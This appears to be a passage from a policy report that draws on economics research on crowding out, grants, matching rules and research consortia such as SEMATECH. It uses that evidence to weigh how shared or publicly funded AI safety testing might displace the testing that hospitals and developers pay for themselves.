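Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, used the same starting amounts as Bolton and Katok but replaced the recipient with a charity that each participant chose from a list. They told only some participants that the charity's money came from a tax on them. According to Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, displacement was complete when participants could see that they had paid a tax, and otherwise zero.

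A participant who cared only about how much the charity received would have cut her gift either way, because the charity got the same extra $3. Participants seem instead to have counted a tax as part of their own giving when they knew about it. This could matter for top-slicing, because hospital managers who see a £6,000 deduction labelled "shared AI testing" may feel that they have already paid for their testing. They may not make that connection if they just receive a smaller general budget.

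### When others already provide a lot

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether displacement depends on how much others already provide. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The American Red Cross would give the child books, using a foundation's fixed donation and whatever the student added from an allowance of $40 or $46. Nobody else was buying books for that child, so each student knew exactly what their gift would add.

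The researchers raised the foundation's donation by $6 and cut the student's allowance by the same amount. When the donation rose from $4 to $10, students cut their gifts by 97% of the $6. When it rose from $28 to $34, they cut their gifts by 82% of the $6. Once a child already has plenty of books, a few more matter less, and the satisfaction of giving becomes a larger part of the reason to give. The evidence for the drop from 97% to 82% is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

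In other rounds, the foundation gave more but the student's allowance stayed at $40. Displacement was 64% at the lower level of foundation giving and about 42% at the higher one. These rounds are closest to the situation of a hospital that receives free tests from an institute funded by general taxation, because the foundation's extra giving didn't come out of the student's own money.

The averages hide large differences between students. The researchers estimate that 37 students cared only about what the child received, 33 cared about both that and their own giving, and eight cared only about their own giving. If users of a central testing service vary this much, the service could replace nearly all of the testing at one hospital and none at another.

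The table compares the estimates. The figures for Chan and colleagues come from a 2014 draft of *Why Do People Give?*.

| Experiment | Change in provision | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Tax of two tokens out of seven | 71.5% |
| Sutter and Weck-Hannemann | The same tax | Almost 100% |
| Chan and colleagues | Two sizes of tax | 67% or 96% |
| Bolton and Katok | $3 moved from giver to recipient | 73.7% |
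| Eckel and colleagues | $3 moved from giver to charity | 0% or 100%, depending on the description |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | $6 taken from giver, low provision | 97% |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | $6 taken from giver, high provision | 82% |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | $6 of outside money, low provision | 64% |
| Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues | $6 of outside money, high provision | About 42% |

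### Why data on real donations look different

Studies of real donations find much less displacement. In a meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*, De Wit and Bekkers (2017) found that an additional $1 of government support was associated on average with $0.64 less in private donations in experiments, but $0.06 more in nonexperimental data. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, review four theoretical perspectives on how government funding affects donations and find that none sufficiently explains such varied results.

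Part of the gap probably comes from what donors know. Participants in most experiments see exactly how much someone else has provided, whereas most donors don't know how much the government gives to a charity, so they can't cut their donations in response. Eckel and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since merely telling people about the tax made displacement complete.

Real donations also respond to events that affect government spending. After an earthquake, both the government and private donors give more to relief charities. A researcher who compares the two totals may see crowding in, even if each donor would have given more without the government's help. The $0.06 figure is therefore weak evidence that public money causes people to donate more. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the "government" contribution themselves.

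Bolton and Katok suggest that a government grant can also persuade donors that a cause is important or that they have a duty to help. An arbitrary starting amount in a laboratory has much less moral weight. A testing institute's work might similarly convince hospital managers that AI failures are a serious risk.

The number of donors may matter too, since Ribar and Wilhelm's theory usually predicts little displacement in very large groups. The drop from 97% to 82% in the book experiment is consistent with this but is far too small to close the gap. The researchers' fitted model implies that outside money would displace almost nothing once others had given more than about $62 per child, but they tested amounts only up to $34.

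De Wit and Bekkers also found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to report displacement than studies of direct government spending. Direct spending is more like funding an institute that runs tests itself, and a subsidy is more like a grant to a hospital's own testing team. The studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of support.

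For AI testing, the most important difference between experiments and ordinary giving seems to be what donors know. A hospital has to know about a free testing service to use it, and its managers will probably compare what the service covers with what they already buy. In this respect, the hospital is more like a participant in an experiment than a typical donor, so evidence that donations fall only slightly when others provide should give a central provider little reassurance.

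### Matches and rebates

A funder can make giving cheaper with either a match or a rebate. Suppose a donor wants a charity to receive $10 and is willing to pay $5. With a one-for-one match, she gives $5 and the funder adds $5. With a 50% rebate, she gives $10 and gets $5 back. Either way, it costs her $5 and the charity receives $10, so a careful donor should treat the two alike.

People respond much more strongly to matches than to rebates. In a meta-analysis, Clochard, Imai and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates. The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in what the charity receives when the donor's cost of giving it a dollar rises by 1%.

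If the donor's cost of getting a dollar to the charity falls by 10%, the charity receives an estimated 29% more under a match and 8% more under a rebate. The donor's own spending, after any rebate, rises by about 16% under the match and falls by about 3% under the rebate.

Habit could explain much of the difference between how donors respond to matches and rebates. If a donor always writes a $10 cheque, the charity receives more under a match, but she keeps any rebate. Her elasticity would be −1 for matches and 0 for rebates, a gap of 1 compared with the measured 1.71. Clochard and colleagues still find a gap outside the laboratory, but a smaller one.

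A hospital's finance office probably compares net costs more carefully than a donor does, so it may care less whether the subsidy is a match or a rebate. But a match has a practical advantage because the funder's contribution goes straight into testing. A rebate may go into the hospital's general account, where the testing team has to compete with other departments for it.

### What carries over to a testing budget

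Experiments isolate how people respond to someone else's contribution by holding almost everything else constant. Participants decide alone, can usually keep whatever they don't give, and finish within a couple of hours. The students in Andreoni's experiment earned an average of $13.36 each. He notes that his design deliberately excludes peer pressure, political commitment and institutional considerations. All of these could affect a testing budget.

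The percentages themselves therefore don't apply to AI safety testing. Students' feelings about a child who has lost her home are a poor guide to how much a hospital values its own tests. A developer also gets practical benefits from testing its own models that players in a public-goods game don't get, and these benefits should make displacement lower among developers.

Some of the comparisons between treatments are more likely to hold outside the lab. As theory predicts, people cut their contributions more when the central money was taken from their own funds than when it came from another source, and a budget holder has the same reason to do so. The effect of knowing about a tax could also apply to a manager who sees a deduction for shared testing.

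The experiments are least informative about timing. If a free service saves a testing manager £60,000 halfway through the year, she can't keep the money and may not be allowed to spend it outside testing. She might buy other tests to use it up, and displacement that year would then be close to zero. The finance director could later notice the saving and cut the next year's testing budget by £60,000.

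## Field studies of central grants and the conditions attached to them

Studies of government grants can follow budgets for years, whereas laboratory experiments end too soon to show what a finance director does with next year's budget. Much of the best evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government helps states pay for roads and hospitals, and both federal and state governments help fund school districts. States and school districts resemble hospitals and testing institutes more than students in a laboratory do, because they have finance offices and competing claims on their money. But they mostly receive cash, while users of a shared testing resource mostly receive a service.

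### A grant as extra income

Suppose a town's residents have a combined income of *M*. They divide it between a public service, *G*, and everything else, *c*, to maximise

β ln *G* + (1 − β) ln *c*

A town's residents have income *M* and spend β*M* on the service, so β is the share of any extra income that goes to it. If the state gives the town a grant of *A* for the service, residents can cut their local taxes and behave as if their income had risen to *M* + *A*. Spending on the service then rises by only β*A*. If β is 0.08, a $1 million grant adds $80,000 to the service and pays for $920,000 of tax cuts, a displacement rate of 92%.

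Ordering the town to spend the grant on the service doesn't change this, as long as the town would have spent at least $1 million on it anyway. The town can spend the whole grant as instructed and withdraw $920,000 of its own money. The economists David Bradford and Wallace Oates worked out this equivalence between a grant and a tax cut in 1971.

Standard theory predicts that most states will spend roughly 5% to 10% of an unconditional grant on extra public services, the same share as from an equal rise in local incomes. Politicians have usually expected grants to add more than that. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) gives an example from 1835, when the federal government had a surplus and no debt. Congress decided to share the surplus among the states, and Senator Henry Clay predicted that it would pay for public works in every part of the country. Many studies have found much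 larger increases in spending than the theory predicts, some close to 100% of the grant. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because money seems to stick where it hits.

Some of the flypaper effect may come from how researchers measured it, so a testing institute that gives hospitals money for testing may still need to worry about displacement. *The Flypaper Effect*, a later review by Robert Inman with the same title, lists several possible errors. Researchers may have mistaken matching grants, which make a service cheaper, for lump sums. They may also have left out something that affects both grants and spending.

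### Need and politics bias simple comparisons

Differences in need can make grants appear to displace more local spending than they do. Title I, the main federal programme for schools with poor pupils, gives more money to districts with more poor children. Those districts also raise less locally because their residents have less to tax. A simple comparison of districts would therefore show low local spending where grants were high, even if no district had cut its own spending.

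Studies can underestimate how much central grants displace local spending when political support for a project increases both. In the 1980s, Massachusetts wanted to move an elevated highway in central Boston underground, a project later known as the Big Dig. Tip O'Neill, a Massachusetts congressman and then Speaker of the House, secured federal money for it. The state's highway grants and highway spending then rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. The state's desire for the road caused both increases, so the correlation does not show that the grants caused the spending.

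AI testing grants would be open to the same biases. A ministry might send testing money to hospitals that had suffered AI failures, or to hospitals whose managers cared enough about testing to apply.

### Opposite answers from the same highway programme

The Big Dig example comes from Brian Knight, who tried to remove the political bias in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002). He reasoned that states with powerful members of Congress get more highway money for reasons unrelated to how much their residents want roads. The House transportation committee, which had a member from South Dakota but none from North Dakota, earmarked six times as much for South Dakota's projects as for North Dakota's. Knight therefore used only the part of each state's grants that he could predict from its members' committee seats, party and years in office.

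*The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight 2000), an earlier version of the paper, covers 1983 to 1997. A simple comparison suggests that an extra dollar of grants raised highway spending by more than a dollar. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the estimate to about a dollar. The estimate based on political power was only 12 cents, a displacement rate of 88%. Its standard error was 42 cents, so it is compatible with displacement from about 6% to 170%.

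Two decades later, Leduc and Wilson (2022) reproduced Knight's result in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States* and then changed his method in stages.

| Method | Extra highway spending per $1 of grants |
|---|---|
| Knight's method and period | About $0 |
| Allowing for changes that affect all states in a given year | $0.53 |
| Also extending the data to 2018 | $1.56 |
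| Also replacing political power with the funding formula | $1.17 |

Allowing for shared changes removes the effect of events such as recessions, which can alter grants and state spending at the same time. The last change, which replaces political power with the formula that divides most highway money among states, matters most for precision. Political power was a weak predictor of grants, and a weak predictor can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. The formula predicts grants far better, and it uses road and traffic figures that are three years old, so a state's current plans can't affect them.

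For these reasons, Leduc and Wilson's estimate is more convincing than Knight's. They also find that over six years, states spent about $1.30 more on highways for each extra dollar of grants, so the grants led states to add some of their own money. States with high savings put more of the grant money into highways, possibly because they needed it less elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital in financial trouble would have more reason to use a testing grant to free its own money for nurses.

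The history of this programme shows the risk of relying on a single estimate. For years, the Congressional Budget Office used the higher displacement estimates that Knight's work supported to judge how much federal grants would affect the economy.

### School money over three years

Title I shows timing more clearly. Its grants depend on the number of poor children in each district, and until the late 1990s those counts came from the national census, which is taken only once every ten years. When the 1990 census figures came into use in 1993, thousands of districts suddenly gained or lost money, even though poverty had barely changed from one year to the next.

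*Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2003) used these jumps to compare about 7,000 districts, roughly half of which could expect to gain.

| Effect of an extra $1 per pupil from Title I | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local revenue per pupil | −$0.20 | −$0.95 | −$1.21 |
| Total revenue per pupil | +$0.98 | +$0.54 | −$0.04 |

In the first year, nearly all of the federal increase added to the districts' total funding, so a study that stopped then would have found a strong flypaper effect. By the third year, local governments had cut their own contributions by more than the federal increase, and the districts had no more in total than they would have had without it. Spending on teaching rose by $1.40 per extra dollar in the first year, but by only 12 cents by the third.

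The estimates are imprecise, and Gordon advises readers to rely on their direction more than their size. The first-year teaching estimate has a standard error of 55 cents, and the third-year estimate has a similar margin, so a good part of the money might still have reached classrooms after three years. The growing fall in local revenue is much clearer. It also fits how districts budget, since a district may have set its taxes before it knows about a grant but can change them the next year. An evaluation of a shared AI testing service should therefore run for at least three budget years.

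Some displacement occurred within the first year, but only inside the school budget. Each extra dollar of Title I funding came with a 43-cent cut in support services such as administration, maintenance and transport. Total school spending could therefore rise by a dollar while some services lost money. A hospital that receives a grant to test AI tools could similarly move staff from general cybersecurity to the project.

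Other studies of Title I find that more of the grant money went to additional spending. Martin Feldstein estimated in 1978 that each grant dollar raised total spending by about 80 cents. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, studied the programme's introduction in the South in the 1960s and found a rise of 50 cents per dollar in the average district. The rise was larger in districts less able to offset the grant by cutting local taxes. Grants to hospitals that do no testing today are the least likely to displace local money, because those hospitals have no testing budget to cut.

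### When voters set the budget

In 1997, New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled that the state's school funding system was unconstitutional. Local property taxes provided most of the money, and spending was very unequal. Sunapee, a lakeside town, spent $8,233 per pupil, while nearby Claremont spent $4,223 despite a tax rate about twice as high. The state responded in 1999 with new grants that tripled state funding for the typical district and came with no conditions on their use.

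Lutz (2010), in *Taxation with Representation*, found that New Hampshire towns used about 90 cents of each grant dollar to cut taxes, which is close to the textbook prediction. Voters knew about the money because the reform that provided it was the biggest political issue of the time. In most towns, they could also decide how to use it, since residents vote directly on school and town budgets, often at a public meeting.

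Lutz reports in an earlier version of the paper that poorer communities spent more of the same grant on schools than wealthier ones did. An average displacement rate can therefore hide a considerable benefit to the users with the least money.

The New Hampshire evidence doesn't settle what a hospital would do, because a hospital's managers can't hand the savings to taxpayers. But the ministry that sets hospital budgets can cut them if it knows about the grant. In Gordon's study, local governments changed what they gave to schools, and some districts depended on a city or county for all of their local money. A researcher who asked only school managers whether they had cut spending might have missed these changes.

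### Health aid and money outside the budget

Donors worry that when they pay for clinics or medicines in a poorer country, its government moves its own money elsewhere. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) examined how governments' own health spending varied with aid and other factors. In the long run, a government spent about one dollar less of its own money on health for every extra dollar of health aid, according to a summary of the study in *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a post by CSAE, an Oxford centre that studies African economies.

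*Public financing of health in developing countries* also reports that governments in low-income countries doubled their own health spending over 12 years, to $18 billion in 2006. It claims that they would have spent even more if they had received less aid.

David Roodman, then at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, doubted that the statistics could prove that aid leads governments to spend less. Donors may instead give more to countries whose governments already spend little, or a third factor may affect both. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by using earlier values of their variables to predict later ones. This works only if the earlier values affect today's health budget solely through the variables in the model, which is hard to be sure of when officials write each budget by adjusting the last.

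Outsiders also couldn't check the calculation quickly, because the institute behind the research didn't share the data and code until January 2012, almost two years after publication, according to Roodman's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012).

A different objection, from Van de Sijpe (2013) in *The fungibility of health aid reconsidered*, is that some aid never passes through the recipient government's budget. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health, and a donor provides $20 million, half through the treasury and half by paying foreign doctors directly. The government's accounts show $110 million of health spending. A researcher who subtracts all $20 million of aid will conclude that the government spent only $90 million of its own money and that displacement was 50%, even though the government did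 not cut its spending.

Van de Sijpe finds that, under plausible assumptions about this off-budget aid, the result of complete displacement no longer holds. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013), in *The Fungibility of Health Aid*, agree that the distinction is important but think that he overstates its effect and that the original data captured on-budget aid well enough. Partial displacement remains plausible, but complete displacement has not been proven.

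Shared AI testing is mostly off-budget in this sense. A hospital that borrows a government's red team or gets free model credits may record neither in its accounts. If researchers then subtract the value of this help from the hospital's recorded spending, they will underestimate what the hospital itself spent, as in the example.

### How states collected a match without paying their share

Matching is the obvious safeguard, since theory predicts that recipients contribute more when central funders match what they spend. But it works only if the funder can tell whether the recipient really paid. In the US, states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government pays a share of what they spend. It has repeatedly proved hard to tell whether states really paid their own share.

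From 1989, Medicaid let states make extra payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients. *Fiscal Shenanigans, Targeted Federal Health Care Funds, and Patient Mortality* (Baicker and Staiger, 2005) explains how a state could claim federal matching funds without contributing its own money. For example, the state pays a county hospital $100 million, and the federal government reimburses the state $50 million. The county then sends $50 million back to the state. The hospital gains $50 million, all of it federal money, at no net cost to the state.

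Some states went further and made a profit. Michigan once paid $277 million to a county nursing facility, which wired $271 million back the same day and kept $6 million. The federal government covered half of the original payment, or about $138 million, so the state gained about $132 million.

Diversion also made real payments cheaper for the state. Suppose the federal share is 50% and a state has three private hospitals and one public one, all the same size. The rules require it to treat them alike, so it pays each an extra $1 million. It gets $2 million from Washington and takes back $1 million from the public hospital. The state has spent $1 million to give the private hospitals $3 million, or 33 cents per dollar instead of 50. In Baicker and Staiger's model, the state's cost for each extra dollar to private hospitals is

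1 − *m* / (1 − *p*)

where *m* is the federal share and *p* is the share of hospitals that are public. With half of the hospitals public, the cost falls to zero, and only a federal cap would stop the state from raising payments further. The federal government pays more for less, because the public hospitals gain nothing from the increase.

Extreme cases like Michigan's were exceptions. Baicker and Staiger cite an estimate that states captured 19% of these payments overall. But the pattern of payments suggests that many states favoured facilities from which they could recover money. State-owned facilities outside acute care, many of them mental hospitals, provided 2.1% of Medicaid patient days but received 19% of the payments.

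To see how the diversion affected patients, Baicker and Staiger identified the states best able to recover payments, then compared changes in death rates with the money that hospitals kept. Payments that stayed with hospitals were associated with significant falls in patient deaths. Payments to public hospitals in the states that diverted them had no significant effect. More patients survived their hospital stay, but severity of illness and later deaths didn't change in the same way. This pattern suggests that better hospital care was the reason.

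This is stronger evidence than a spending record alone because it shows whether the money bought what the funder wanted. Planted faults could provide the same check on AI testing grants.

### Closing one loophole and opening another

States could do something similar with nursing homes. Hackmann, Rojas and Ziebarth (2026), in *Creative Financing and Public Moral Hazard*, describe a scheme in which Pennsylvania paid about $300 million to 23 county-owned homes. That brought in about $400 million of federal money. The homes kept $1.5 million, and nearly all of the $700 million went back to the state.

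A federal reform in 2003 effectively stopped states from diverting money through private nursing homes. Indiana responded by getting county-owned hospitals to acquire the licences of private homes, which the same companies continued to run. Publicly owned homes rose from 5% of the state's total in 2000 to 90% in 2017. Indiana wrote into law that the purpose was to "maximize the amount of federal financial participation".

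Hackmann and colleagues used 24 federal audits covering several states to measure how much money such schemes diverted. Official payment rates were about a quarter higher than what the homes kept. This gap raised the effective federal share of the cost by an average of 14 percentage points.

In Indiana, the homes also filled more beds. Medicaid days rose by about 5% after a licence changed hands, largely because homes took in more people with dementia. The quality of care in each home didn't measurably change, but the lowest-quality homes had the largest increases. Among the 11% of dementia patients whose choice of care changed, one-year mortality rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points.

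Hackmann and colleagues conclude from this that a funder can only attach conditions to what it can check. The federal government could count days of care and see the official price, but couldn't see how much money the home kept or how good the care was. Its match therefore rewarded more days of care, wherever they took place. An AI testing programme that matched spending per test would have the same weakness. A hospital could run hundreds of cheap published tests and skip the difficult one on its own patients' records. The programme could instead pay for a complete local evaluation that an outside expert had read, though the expert's time would add to the cost.

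A capped match can also fail to raise spending, even if nobody evades its rules. Federal highway money usually pays 80% or 90% of a project up to a fixed total. Knight notes that nearly every state was already spending more than it needed to collect its full allocation. The match gave those states no reason to spend more. Suppose a ministry matches hospital testing pound for pound up to £40,000, and a hospital already spends £100,000. The hospital can cut its own spending to £60,000 and still collect the full £40,000, so total spending on testing doesn't rise. Matching only spending above last year's level would avoid this, but a hospital that expected the scheme could cut its spending the year before.

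### Rules that protect past spending

Funders can also tell recipients not to cut their own spending. Title I's maintenance-of-effort rule requires a district's state and local revenue to stay at or above 90% of the previous year's level, measured either in total or per pupil, as the district chooses. If revenue falls below that level, the district loses some of its Title I money in proportion to the shortfall.

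Gordon calls the rule irrelevant for even the poorest districts, except perhaps as moral pressure. Title I provided only about 2% of the average district's spending. A district with $20 million of state and local revenue that receives a new $400,000 grant could cut its own funding by the full $400,000 and still be at 98% of the previous year's level. The displacement in her study didn't generally break the rule, so stricter enforcement wouldn't have stopped it.

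The floor also falls when spending falls. A district that cut its revenue by 10% three years in a row would comply each year, yet would end with 73% of its original revenue. Fixing the floor at the level before the grant began would prevent this, but a district could still keep its spending flat when it would otherwise have raised it.

This gap matters when spending is growing. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in 2004 that total investment in highways had doubled in 20 years, with state and local investment growing faster than federal. Throughout that period, states could easily have met a rule that only required them to maintain past spending, even if federal grants had led them to spend less of their own money than they otherwise would have. AI testing budgets are probably growing too, as organisations buy more AI systems. An organisation with a growing budget could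 spend as much of its own money as last year and still use a grant to replace much of the increase it had planned.

A "supplement, not supplant" clause is meant to cover this case by requiring recipients to add central money to what they would otherwise have spent. Congress strengthened Title I's rules after audits and complaints in the programme's early years. One complaint, from 1970, concerned a New Mexico district that had charged arts and crafts to Title I on the grounds that it improved "small muscle" coordination.

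An auditor can catch a district that starts using federal money to pay for an existing art class. It's much harder to catch a district that hires a new reading teacher with federal money and then doesn't replace a science teacher who retires. The reading teacher is a real addition, so the auditor would have to know whether the district would have replaced the science teacher without the grant. Because the clause applies to individual purchases, it can miss cuts elsewhere in the budget.

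A ban on using grants to replace local money can also leave an unfair starting point in place. Marguerite Roza and her colleagues argue in *How Title I Funds Fit into District Allocation Patterns* (2005) that Title I money should raise spending on pupils in poor schools instead of filling gaps that districts create when they divide up their own budgets. A hospital group could similarly keep its testing staff at its main hospital and use a grant to pay for the only testing at a small rural one. The group would comply with the ban because the grant replaced none of its own spending. A funder could ask the group to show that it divides its own testing money by a rule that ignores the grant. That would be easier to audit than a guess about what the group would have spent without the grant, but it wouldn't stop the group from reducing testing everywhere.

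### A floor with a heavier penalty

The US law on drug-review fees uses a stronger version of the same idea. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to review medicines. To keep the fees from replacing public money, the law bars the FDA from collecting them unless Congress appropriates at least a set amount for the agency. Since a 1997 revision, that amount has been the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also keep spending a minimum amount of its public money on drug review, though the law allows a small shortfall.

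This floor doesn't drop when spending falls, and the penalty can be much larger than the saving. If cutting public funding by $10 million lost a legislature $500 million in fees, it would have a strong reason to restore the funding. Under Title I's rule, by comparison, a district that cuts too far loses only a proportionate part of its grant.

Even with the floor, fees can pay for all of the programme's growth. Suppose public money for reviews stays at $100 million after inflation while the total cost rises from $150 million to $400 million. Fees then rise from a third of the total to three-quarters, even though Congress has met the condition every year. An agency can also protect drug review by cutting something the law doesn't cover, such as food inspection. Congress wrote the condition and can change it when it renews the fees every five years.

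A similar condition could protect CAISI's public funding if Congress ever charged developers for testing. The law could let CAISI collect fees only in years when its appropriation was at least $10 million, its current level. But if fees brought in another $90 million, developers would provide 90% of the centre's income, and the condition would not protect its independence from them.

### Who can't afford to match

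Requirements meant to stop large recipients from free-riding can exclude small ones. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in its 2021 infrastructure law, offered $1 billion over four years. It required recipients to pay 10% of a project's cost in the first year, rising by ten percentage points a year to 40% in the fourth. It also barred them from using the grants to replace state or local money.

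A town that wanted a $100,000 project had to contribute $10,000 in the first year but $40,000 in the fourth. A large city might already have the money in its security budget. If it can count the hours of staff it already employs, the match may cost it nothing extra, and it will look like a committed partner. A small town with one part-time IT worker has few staff hours to count and may have no one who can complete the application.

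Matching grants give the most money to organisations that could already pay, which may be the ones whose testing needs the least help. This is a bad outcome where safety depends on the weakest member, as it does when a county and its towns share a network.

The cybersecurity programme eased its matching requirement in three ways. The federal government could waive the match for economic hardship, and a state could pay a town's share. The match was also ten percentage points lower for groups of applicants than for single ones, so groups paid nothing in the first year and 30% in the fourth. This discount encouraged towns to buy together, which could save them money beyond the grant.

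Medicaid adjusts for wealth instead. When Baicker and Staiger wrote, the federal government paid 50% of costs in wealthier states and up to 82% in the poorest. A testing fund could use a similar scale, asking a large developer or a rich hospital group to match its grant pound for pound and a small public hospital to contribute £1 for every £9 from the fund. A hospital with no testing budget has no spending for a grant to displace, so there's little reason to make it match. The fund could ask it to name a person responsible for running the tests, which would be more useful than a token payment.

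### When the centre takes the money first

In England, representatives of the state schools that councils maintain can vote to return part of those schools' budgets to the council for shared services, such as behaviour support or cover for staff on trade union duties. This is a form of top-slicing, and schools that disagree still have to pay if the vote passes. Academies, which are state schools outside council control, receive the equivalent money themselves and can decide whether to buy the service.

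The maintained schools give up the money and the freedom to buy a different service or none. They keep a collective vote, which most hospitals would not have if a ministry deducted the cost of AI testing from their budgets. A school that has to pay can't free-ride, but the cost to the remaining schools can rise as others become academies, much as dues can rise when members leave a consortium.

England's Department for Education goes further with copyright. It buys national licences that let all state schools, including academies, copy books, music and other material, and takes the cost out of the grant that councils receive for schools. Schools can no longer choose to go without a licence, but they also don't have to negotiate and pay for each one separately. Most of the local spending this replaces was duplication, since a school gains nothing from a second licence for the same material.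 Published tests of a widely used AI model are similar to these licences, but tests on a hospital's own records are more like behaviour support, where needs differ between schools.

In New Hampshire, about a fifth of communities, known as donor towns, collected more from the new statewide property tax than the state thought their schools needed. They had to send the excess to the state, which passed it on to poorer towns. Lutz reports that the typical donor town gave up about $1,550 per pupil. These payments covered a tenth of the new grants, and other state revenue paid for the rest.

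The money went to other towns' schools instead of a shared service, but like any organisation after a deduction, the donor towns had to either spend less on their own schools or find the money elsewhere. Lutz treats the payments as negative grants. If donor towns responded as recipients did, with local taxes changing by 92 cents for each dollar, they covered about $1,430 of the $1,550 per pupil by raising taxes and about $120 by cutting school spending.

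A hospital can't raise taxes, so a deduction for shared AI testing would force its managers to cut something. If they can see what the deduction is for, they may well cut their own testing team's budget. The ministry could reduce this risk by taking the money from a national budget before it calculates each hospital's share, so that no hospital sees a separate charge to make up. But hospitals would then find it harder to tell what the service cost them or to object if it was poor value.

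## Field studies of companies, research consortia and non-profits

Developers run about two-thirds of the safety tests in their published reports, and they probably have the largest local budgets for AI testing. Studies of states and school districts may not predict how developers would respond to outside help, because companies have competitors and can keep whatever they save. Research and development (R&D) is a closer comparison, and economists have studied how companies change their R&D spending when somebody else pays for similar work.

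### SEMATECH: a shared laboratory for chip makers

In the 1980s, American chip makers were losing sales to Japanese competitors. In 1987, fourteen of the American companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half.

In its early years, SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, tested it and told its members what it had learned, partly so that they wouldn't each have to test the same machines. It didn't design or sell chips. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* describes SEMATECH as driven by metrology, the science of measurement. It was therefore closer to a shared testing service than most research programmes are.

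Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5%, and one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

SEMATECH members could choose how much to spend on their own research. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American companies, including six members, using data from 1970 to 1993.

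| R&D as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

The gap in this table exaggerates SEMATECH's effect, because new companies that did a lot of research may have joined the second group. Irwin and Klenow therefore allowed for permanent differences between companies, changes that affected all of them in a given year, each company's age and its R&D share the year before. They estimated that membership lowered a company's R&D, including its SEMATECH dues, by between 1.0% and 1.8% of sales. At 1.4%, the six members spent about $300 million less in 1991 than they would have without SEMATECH, which reduced the sample's total R&D by 9%.

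The six companies thus cut their spending by about $1.50 for each dollar of SEMATECH's budget, a displacement rate of 150% if the $200 million budget is counted only once. But every member could use the same results. If each of the six valued them at the full $200 million, they received $1.2 billion worth in total, and the displacement rate was 25%.

### Less duplication or less research?

Irwin and Klenow think the members mostly stopped duplicating one another's work. Suppose each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces 20 cents of a member's own. If SEMATECH's budget is $200 million, a member can cut its in-house research by $40 million and pay at most $15 million in dues. It spends at least $25 million less and has access to as much knowledge as before. If so, the fall in spending was a saving, and companies had enough reason to form the consortium without a subsidy.

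The less favourable reading assumes that the government wanted SEMATECH to commit its members to more research that helps the whole industry, because companies are tempted to free-ride on such work. If so, the members' total research spending should have risen, by up to 1% of sales, but it fell. They may have done some of the intended research and cut other work by more, or they may have used public money to replace research they would have paid for anyway.

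R&D spending alone can't settle this. Irwin and Klenow also looked at productivity, but their estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Members' profits rose by an estimated 5% to 7% of sales compared with other companies', much more than the 1.4% they saved on R&D, so something else must have helped them. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and past members what had happened, but only five replied. Two said SEMATECH had made their research more efficient and let them spend less. The other three said their total R&D hadn't changed, which means they paid their dues out of the research budget. Developers that contribute to a shared testing fund could easily do the same by taking the money from their own testing teams.

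The estimate is also shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found that 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. They also found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results and misplaced a decimal point. One published estimate, a fall of about one percentage point, should have been about a hundredth of a point. Giving large companies more weight still produced a fall of 1.5 points, so the result depends heavily on the biggest firms.

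Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, which made the estimates even less precise. They still conclude, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably lowered its members' R&D somewhat. But they reject the idea that a fall in spending proves the members were only removing duplication, because shared research can also complement a company's own. Suppose two companies each need $10 million of groundwork before they can spend $5 million on a project worth $12 million. Neither will start alone, because the total cost would be $15 million. If they split the groundwork, each pays $10 million in total and goes ahead. A consortium could make some projects worthwhile in this way and still lower total spending if it removed enough duplication elsewhere.

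SEMATECH also had trouble limiting its benefits to members. At first, equipment makers that developed a machine with its help couldn't sell that machine to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in 1991. Flamm and Wang cite some evidence that the stock market value of non-members rose after SEMATECH announced technical results. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing advanced production methods to giving grants to equipment makers.

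The remaining members kept paying, and after federal funding ended in 1996 they contributed more than they had while the government was sharing the cost. This is good evidence that they valued the work, and it suggests that by the end the subsidy had been displacing some of their own contributions. However, the consortium was changing at the same time and soon brought in foreign companies.

### Defence research and private research

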